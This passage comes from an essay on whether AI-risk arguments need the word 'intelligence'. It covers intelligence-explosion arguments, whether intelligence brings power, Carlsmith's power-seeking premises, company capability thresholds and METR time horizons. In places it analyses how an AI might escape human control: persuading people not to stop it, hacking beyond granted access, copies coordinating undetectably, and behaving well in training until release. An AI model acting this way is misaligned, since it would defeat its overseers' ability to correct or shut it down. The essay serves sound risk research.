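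One model is not enough to establish a correlation, but this case shows how studying only released models could mislead researchers. If companies hold back capable models that behave badly, ability and good behavior will seem more closely related among released models than training alone makes them. To find out what training does, researchers would also need results for unreleased models.

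## From higher intelligence to loss of human control

A system with bad goals is an existential risk only if people cannot stop it. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because the company still controlled the model. According to the control premise, nobody could do the same to a superintelligence. The premise combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: machines will become far more intelligent than people, and their greater intelligence will give them power over people.

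### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's idea of an intelligence explosion as an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. Equivalence: there will be AI.
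2. Extension: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, and each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He supports extension by pointing out that engineers can usually improve a method once it has worked. If a learning algorithm produces a machine as intelligent as a person, a better algorithm should produce a more intelligent one. Human reproduction is an exception, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

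Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence will grow more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total increase will never reach 22 percent.

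The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains like these would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. That makes the argument valid, but leaves open whether real machines would keep improving by that much.

Chalmers also offered a version for people who doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence. Like his method of elimination, it does without the disputed word. It needs two capacities:

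- G is self-amplifying: systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming ability might be an example.
- H is something people care about, such as skill at science or war. It has to rise with G, but the link can be loose, as long as a high enough level of G brings any given level of H.

If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G will explode and H will increase with it. A system may not need H itself, provided it can build another system that has it. For example, a system that programs brilliantly but negotiates badly might create an excellent negotiator. This version of the argument requires no measure of intelligence, but it does require evidence that the capacities are linked, which Chalmers considers an open question.

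### When other abilities lag behind

Suppose an AI system's research, planning and persuasion skills all start at 1. Its research skill doubles with each generation, while its planning and persuasion improve by less each time. Planning gains 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. Persuasion gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.

| Generation | Research skill | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
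| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.02 | 1.999 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.65 | 1.999999 |

Persuasion never reaches 2, however skilled the system becomes at research, so it fails Chalmers's condition for H. Planning meets the condition because, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gains that shrink this slowly still add up without limit. But planning passes 3 in the tenth generation and doesn't pass 10 until generation 12,366. Chalmers's condition can therefore be met even if an explosion in research skill brings only modest progress in other abilities for thousands of generations.

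A ceiling does not guarantee safety either. If the most persuasive person in the world is at 1.1 on this scale, a machine at 1.9 might be able to persuade anyone not to stop it.

### What would explode

Marcus Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis, but in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) he complained that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" defining intelligence, which leaves it unclear what an explosion would consist of. Hutter imagined a simulated society running on ever faster computers. If the inhabitants sped up together with their surroundings, they would notice only that the outside world seemed to be slowing down. People watching from outside would soon see only incomprehensible activity. It isn't obvious that this explosion in speed would also be an explosion in intelligence.

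*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who says that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, no matter how fast the dog thinks.

Hutter and Legg's measure of universal intelligence has a maximum, the score of AIXI, so at face value intelligence in this sense cannot explode. Hutter compares this to tic-tac-toe, where no amount of computing power can improve on perfect play. A different scale can make the same progress look explosive. If a program's intelligence I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, then 1/(1 − I) rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter adds that a tiny lead might still decide who gains power, as a split second can decide a race. A defender of the control premise can therefore accept a ceiling on intelligence, but has to explain what a given lead would enable a machine to do.

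Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the question more specific. An explosion requires a machine to get better only at the tasks involved in improving itself, so researchers can ask how hard it is to improve at those. Benthall starts from an equation of Bostrom's:

growth in intelligence per year = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is a system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom calls design effort "optimization power", a term Yudkowsky uses for a different quantity, measured in bits. If a system's design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

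Benthall then considers prediction, which self-improvement requires. A system could predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. But it can't calculate more accurately once its calculations are perfect, or faster than its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to get its data from the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions explosively just by rewriting itself.

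This is a good argument against a scenario in which a program becomes superintelligent overnight on a single isolated computer, but it is weaker against one in which an AI company keeps buying chips and collecting data. The limits on accuracy and speed also do not show how far above human ability a system would be when it reached them.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast enough, for long enough, to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

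One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry sustained Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by devoting far more people and money to research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the researchers.

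Growth can also run into bottlenecks. Thorstad notes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a calculation but not the rest, the whole calculation can never run more than ten times as fast. Physical limits are another obstacle, since factories and power stations take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear improvement in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

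The evidence from chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Ord observes that the odds therefore rise exponentially when the rating rises linearly.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of equivocating. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers had observed that Alan Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so the example does not show that intelligence brings design ability.

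Chalmers can avoid this charge by talking only about design ability, as his version with G allows. But the example then supports his thesis only if Turing's machines could design machines, which is doubtful. The example is also a single case from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

Thorstad makes a strong case against the claim that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but the control premise may require much less growth than that. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year, even if progress never accelerated further. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to notice each new danger and respond.

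### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already do parts of AI research, but the evidence concerns several different capacities. Ord cites a 2016 study in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 study in which it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a calculation neural networks rely on. Both measure how well AI finds algorithms for well-defined problems. Ord also cites two more recent examples. An Anthropic report on AI that helps write code for new AI systems concerns programming. A project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which AI runs experiments to improve AI systems, concerns testing and refining ideas.

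None of these capacities is the same as the speed of AI research as a whole. Suppose writing code takes up 60 percent of a research team's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 40 percent takes as long as before, so the team works only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would work only 2.5 times as fast. An AI system can therefore do very well on a coding test and still speed up research only modestly, at least until AI can do the rest of the work too.

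Some economic models avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by tracking computational efficiency, or how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI can already do research as well as people. More efficient AI provides more research labor, which then makes AI even more efficient. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the amount of research grows rather than the intelligence of the researchers.

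Ord also proposes measuring generation time, the time it takes for an improvement in AI to contribute to the next improvement. It can be seconds for the software that surrounds a model, months for a new training method, and decades for a new chipmaking method. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate steps, capability can approach infinity by some date only if generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. He thinks this shrinkage is highly unlikely. Even without it, growth could be faster than exponential for a while.

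Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times. This would give warning of a speed-up, but no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because the returns to research may change later.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that power, meaning control over one's environment, differs from intelligence. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded reasoning about advanced AI. They also distinguish power from capability, and expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, they consider superintelligence "incoherent as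 usually conceptualized".

History gives some support to the distinction. People today are probably born no more intelligent than people were 20,000 years ago, but they can cross an ocean in a few hours because they have inherited better tools. A very intelligent machine might likewise be able to do little without tools.

The usual reply is that people had to invent those tools, and that intelligence helps in getting power even if the two are different. Benthall lists what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers": improving intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. A machine skilled at hacking could gain access that nobody gave it, and one skilled at business could pay people to do what it can't do itself. These skills support the control premise only if they are strong enough to overcome the advantages people start with, including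 the help of other AI systems.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) doubts that such skills are enough. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived". If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists ought to be running the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else commercially, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

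A reader replied that an AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. Nothing about intelligence rules that out, but training a system to write code might not produce both abilities. Authority also depends on other people, so even a system that understood politics better than any president could not command an army unless soldiers accepted its orders or mistook them for someone else's.

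"Power" also has more than one meaning. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, which is power to do things, and also gives patients more power to live as they wish. So people do not necessarily lose power when AI gains it.

People could be worse off if AI systems took resources people need or controlled people to prevent interference. Bales argues that whether a system would do so depends partly on its goals and capabilities. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on a stock within the next minute has little reason to control civilization, while one whose goal is to have as much money as possible, forever, may have a strong reason. A weak system could not control people. An extremely powerful one might not benefit from their labor or be threatened by their resistance,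 though it might still harm them by changing the world around them. A system between these extremes might do better by trading with people than by using force, since a failed attack could lead people to shut it down.

### Speed, copies and access

Even a complete test of a single mind would leave out several sources of power, including speed. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. But a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does almost two years of thinking in a week. Hutter suggests that people could record such a system and study it in slow motion, but they would fall ever further behind. *AGI Safety Literature Review* concludes that a large difference in speed would make control very hard. Speed helps less when a plan depends on slow events, such as building a factory.

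The number of copies also matters, although a model gets the same test score whether its developer runs one copy or a million. The reader who replied to Patel suggested that thousands of nearly identical copies might cooperate in ways that people could not prevent or perhaps even detect. However, more copies would not automatically make better decisions, because they would need to divide up the work and correct each other's mistakes. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but that there is no clear link between how many individuals make a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

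Access may matter most. Bales points out that AI systems already trade stocks and operate military drones, and that people may give them much more control over economic and military systems. A mediocre system that runs a national power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one on a computer with no network connection. Developers can limit access without making a system less intelligent, although a system good at hacking or persuasion may get around those limits. A safety assessment should therefore consider how fast a system runs, how many copies exist and what they can access, as well as how well one copy performs on a test.

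### Three definitions in the control premise

Each of the main definitions requires an extra assumption to get from "more intelligent" to "in control":

| Meaning of intelligence | Extra assumption |
|---|---|
| Optimization power | The machine can steer the real world, against human resistance, as well as it steers outcomes in a game or simulator |
| Success at goals in many environments | Its advantage on average is also an advantage in human society, with the resources and access it has there |
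| g | The correlations among abilities continue far beyond the tested population and include abilities that bring power |

Counting only real-world outcomes that people are trying to prevent removes the assumption about optimization power, but the problem then arises in the claim about growth. Chalmers's argument makes it plausible that skill at designing AI systems could amplify itself, but a machine could have a great deal of that skill without being able to defeat anyone. If "intelligence" means research skill in the claim about growth and power in the claim about control, the control premise uses the word in two senses, whatever one thinks of orthogonality.

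Defining intelligence as success at goals in many environments avoids equating it with power, but an average across environments can hide an important weakness. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments the most weight, so a machine could raise its score by solving thousands of simple puzzles without getting any better at negotiating. The formula also specifies which actions an agent can take in each environment, whereas in a real conflict one side may have an army while the other can only communicate by text.

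Chalmers himself warns that the correlations among people's abilities, which g summarizes, may not hold in artificial systems. The general factor in current AI models is better evidence, but it comes from tests that mostly do not involve an opponent.

Researchers could test the missing step in the risk argument by training models only to do better AI research and then measuring whether they also improve at planning, persuasion and hacking. A defender of the argument could also name the dangerous abilities from the start, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does with planning and strategic awareness.

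## Stating the risk argument without the word "intelligence"

Someone who names the dangerous abilities from the start may not need the word "intelligence". People have had doubts about the word since the field began. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, recount that the computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop. A year later, two other founders of the field, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, preferred "complex information processing", according to Language Log's *“Basically pleasant bureaucrat” vs. “Sexy murder poet”* (2026). The post quotes Shalizi, who thinks the duller name would have led to fewer myths. But that name wasn't precise, and Newell and Simon admitted that their language "must still remain vague".

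### Reasons to drop the word

Muehlhauser's *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* applies an informal version of Chalmers's method of elimination to the word "intelligence". It compares the method to Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Muehlhauser mentions a panel at which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky asked whether his argument would apply to a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to Alpha Centauri.

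Muehlhauser's replacement for "intelligence" was "efficient cross-domain optimization". He kept using "intelligence" because it is shorter and asked readers to substitute the longer phrase, which works only if they remember to do it.

Some AI safety researchers prefer "capabilities" or "competence" to "intelligence". They find that "intelligence" starts arguments about whether machines are conscious or really understand anything, although a machine could do great harm without either. The word also makes people think of mathematical skill before political skill, though political skill would be more useful for gaining control of a country.

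LaCroix and colleagues make the broader complaint that many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, and that a speaker can benefit from the second while being ready to retreat to the first. They call this "glosslighting" and stress that it does not require an intention to deceive. For example, a company can advertise an "agent" that pursues goals and makes decisions, then tell a critic that the product is only a program that calls a language model in a loop. The word "intelligence" allows the same retreat. OpenAI's safety framework is about capabilities, but the company has publicly cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rapid rise of "machine intelligence" calls for "extreme caution".

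This criticism applies to reassuring claims about AI as well as to hype. Describing an agent as a loop that calls a language model does not show that it is harmless, because such a loop can break into a computer.

### A comparison with schools

In *Education without intelligence*, Gatley (2025) argues that teachers should avoid calling students intelligent, just as they already avoid calling them stupid. Schools and universities in Britain and the United States use tests of general ability to select students for competitive places and to decide who needs support. Gatley considers both purposes legitimate but thinks the tests harm students who score badly and partly measure family circumstances.

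Gatley considers three ways to repair the concept of intelligence. The philosopher Michael Hand defines it as an aptitude for theoretical activities, which teachers would judge, but their judgments could be as biased as the tests. The psychologist Howard Gardner divides intelligence into several kinds, but most of them correlate with general intelligence, so many of the same children would get the bad labels. The philosopher Catherine Malabou treats intelligence as a process by which a community solves problems, but that doesn't help a teacher identify which child needs help. Gatley therefore recommends replacing intelligence with competence, which is how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. If a student who hopes to study medicine does badly on a science test, her teacher can discuss what went wrong and how to improve, whereas a low score for general ability suggests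 only that she is the wrong sort of candidate.

Gatley limits her conclusion to education, and extending it to AI risk faces two obstacles. Teachers can test competence directly, but nobody can safely test an AI system's ability to take over a country by having it try. Teachers can also wait to see how good a student becomes, whereas developers need to know what a system might be able to do before they release it, and preferably before they train it. Knowing this in advance requires a concept closer to Hand's aptitude.

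### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds his argument around AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
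- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith counts a machine as a planner if treating it as one gives good predictions of its behavior, whether or not it "really" plans. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning in this sense unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions. AlphaGo is a planner but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use the same knowledge in its plans.

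He then argues that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, for instance more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
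5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each step assumes the earlier ones, so multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of the conclusion. Carlsmith gave the first step a probability of about 65 percent. He put the conclusion at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised that estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

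Carlsmith says that very little in his argument depends on the word "intelligence". When he calls a system "more intelligent than humans", he means that it is better at things like planning, learning and communicating. He says he doesn't mean optimization power or the ability to achieve objectives, and he invites readers who dislike the word to use the list of abilities instead.

### The standard argument rewritten

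| Standard argument | In Carlsmith's terms | What now needs support |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect | People will be able to build systems with the three properties, and will want to (steps 1 and 2) | Forecasts for the named tasks, and evidence that useful systems will plan and be strategically aware |
| It would be out of human control | The systems' power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity (step 5) | Evidence that people, with the help of other AI, could not notice and correct the problem in time |
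| Any level of intelligence can go with any goals | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do (step 3) | Evidence about what training produces and how well developers can check it |
| Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk | Some systems will seek power, and the result will be an existential catastrophe (steps 4 and 6) | Evidence about how deployed systems behave, and a reason to think the loss of power would be so bad |

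Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation on "intelligence" no longer applies, because the argument no longer uses the word. They can still object that a system with strategic awareness would question its own goals and give up the bad ones, but this is now a factual objection to step 3. The argument also no longer infers a significant risk from the mere possibility of bad goals, since steps 3 and 4 are about what people are likely to build and deploy. And it does not need an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's doubts about growth through many orders of magnitude weaken it less.

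The argument now depends on claims that the short version left out. Carlsmith acknowledges that step 2 could fail. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and an economy might run mostly on specialized systems that lack both. He gives three reasons to expect these properties anyway: they are useful for many tasks, building planners may be the most efficient way to get other valuable abilities, and the properties may emerge as by-products of sophisticated training. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which supports the first reason in the case of planning.

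*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims that researchers can investigate. One of these claims is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This matters for step 3 because a system that can distinguish training from use could behave well until its developers release it.

The rewritten argument also leaves room for a new equivocation, on "advanced capability." A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at *some* set of powerful tasks. A system that beats the best chemists but has no skill at persuasion or hacking could therefore satisfy step 1, while step 5 might require the skills it lacks. Carlsmith says he deliberately set the standard low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening. To keep the term's meaning fixed, a defender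 has to say which tasks matter for step 5 and use the same list in step 1.

### Generality as a replacement

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to evaluate AI systems by their generality. They show that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, which measures which models' answers people prefer. They conclude that tests of intelligence are a poor guide to usefulness. For a finite list of tasks, their basic definition amounts to:

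generality of a model = Σ Q(t) × f(t), summed over all tasks t

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability of meeting that task. The definition does not assume that any single property of the model produces its success. Dhar and colleagues argue that averaging over many independent tasks also gives a more reliable estimate. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so an average over 100 tasks has about a tenth the error of a result on one task.

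However, someone has to choose Q, just as someone has to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The gain in reliability also applies only to further tasks from the same pool, and a pool of ordinary office work is unlikely to include a struggle with people for control.

Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can mislead, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. They therefore propose another measure, 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. Scores are higher for a model that is reliable up to some level and then fails. But by their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond scores about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. A safety researcher who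 used this measure would also have to report how difficult a task the model can solve.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

Leading AI companies already make many of their safety decisions in terms of capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm" in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could classify the model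 this way and strengthen its safeguards without deciding whether Astra was intelligent.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024, similarly sets "critical capability levels".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, lists "capability or usage" thresholds. Usage matters because the same model is more dangerous in some jobs than in others. One threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". This threshold depends partly on a system's access, which no measure of intelligence includes.

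Another threshold concerns AI research. A model reaches it if it could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for doubling the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to scaling models up by a factor of nine, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

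### A legal definition

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, laws in California, New York and the European Union build on company frameworks like these. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI tries to meet the requirements of several such laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

That act defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because the definition relies on computing power rather than intelligence or capability, developers can tell whether a model is covered before they finish training it, and a court would not have to decide what counts as "superintelligence". But computing power is only a proxy for danger. A more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model below the threshold, and the act would not treat it as a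 frontier model. The act addresses danger directly in a separate definition of catastrophic risk, which lists events such as a model evading its developer's control.

### The case for keeping the word

"Capability" can be too broad, since a strong robot arm and a large bank account also make a system capable. It also suggests that developers can choose each capability separately. Someone who sees deception on a list of dangerous capabilities may reasonably ask why developers don't leave it out. The usual answer is that a model trained to understand people and write persuasively for useful purposes could use the same skills to deceive them. That answer depends on a connection between capabilities that a list does not show.

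A defender of the word "intelligence" can say that it stands for this connection. Carlsmith uses it in much this way when he asks how humans came to build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. He credits a "loose cluster of abilities" that work together, including planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, along with inherited culture and technology. Statistical evidence that AI models' abilities cluster gives some support to a similar idea about machines.

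Dhar and colleagues reply, much as Thomson did about people's test scores, that tasks with overlapping demands could produce such correlations even if no single capacity underlies them. Calling a model intelligent does not explain why its skills improve together. But overlapping demands, like a single capacity, would give researchers a reason to expect untested skills to improve along with tested ones. The risk argument depends on that expectation, whichever explanation is correct, and a list of separate capabilities does not justify it.

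A list can also omit dangers that nobody has thought of. An observer of early humans who listed their dangerous skills might have included throwing stones and setting fires, but not chemistry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI counts a capability as relevant to risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A serious danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would therefore not qualify.

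Companies can extend their lists of dangerous capabilities, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it added harmful manipulation. But someone has to recognize a new danger before adding it. Anthropic's threshold for "aggregate capabilities" gives a broader warning because it responds to rapid progress in general, not just in the listed skills. To do this, it uses a quantity that looks a lot like general intelligence, though it doesn't use that term.

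### Where the vagueness goes

The replacement words are vague too. Carlsmith admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change as technology and society change. He has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he names confusion about concepts like planning as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. LaCroix and colleagues include "planning" and "goals" among the words with a double meaning. Carlsmith's definitions limit that problem because readers can check his argument against them, but a journalist who summarizes the argument may leave them out.

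Naming a capability also leaves open how much of it is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, describes the new framework's structure as more sensible than the old one's but raises concerns about where OpenAI set the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It is also not always clear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold at the time for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

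A threshold can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged in April that this could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. These differ because doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning. It could resolve the ambiguity this way because both meanings described something researchers could try to measure, whereas "twice as intelligent" does not.

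## Which measures support forecasts

Companies use capability thresholds to decide what to do once a model reaches them, but people also want to know when that will happen. To forecast with a concept of intelligence, they need a number that researchers can measure now and that has followed a regular trend in the past. If the forecast is about superintelligence, the number must still be meaningful above the human range. Its values must also correspond to events people care about, because a forecast that a score will reach 170 is useless to someone who doesn't know what a model with that score could do. Forecasters cannot use optimization power or Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because nobody can calculate either for a real system. They mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

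### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long people take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
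2. An AI model attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for attempts in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. The curve is then

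chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance at a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance at an eight-hour one. Its chance at a 30-minute task is 80 percent, so its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes. For real models, the curve can be steeper or flatter than this.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A long list of short problems also doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

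The measure has already shown one forecast to be too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra predicted that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had joined METR, considered her forecast much too conservative.

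However, the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) had just expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, but the newest models still failed few of the tasks. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so it could not have used them to tell whether a model had reached 24 hours. In November it published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

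The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. That kind of error could arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

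Equal proportional increases in time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

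Time horizons are hard to extend past the human range because they depend on how long people take to complete a task. No mathematician had managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since it was posed in 1859, so the problem had no human completion time when AI proved it. METR can ask experts to estimate how long people would need for a task nobody has finished, but that estimate is a guess rather than a measurement.

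The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this problem by comparing models with benchmarks instead of with people. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, using a formula that can be written as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ (sigma) turns the difference between C and D into a score. If α is 1, a model scores 50 percent when C equals D, 73 percent when C is 1 higher than D, and 88 percent when C is 2 higher.

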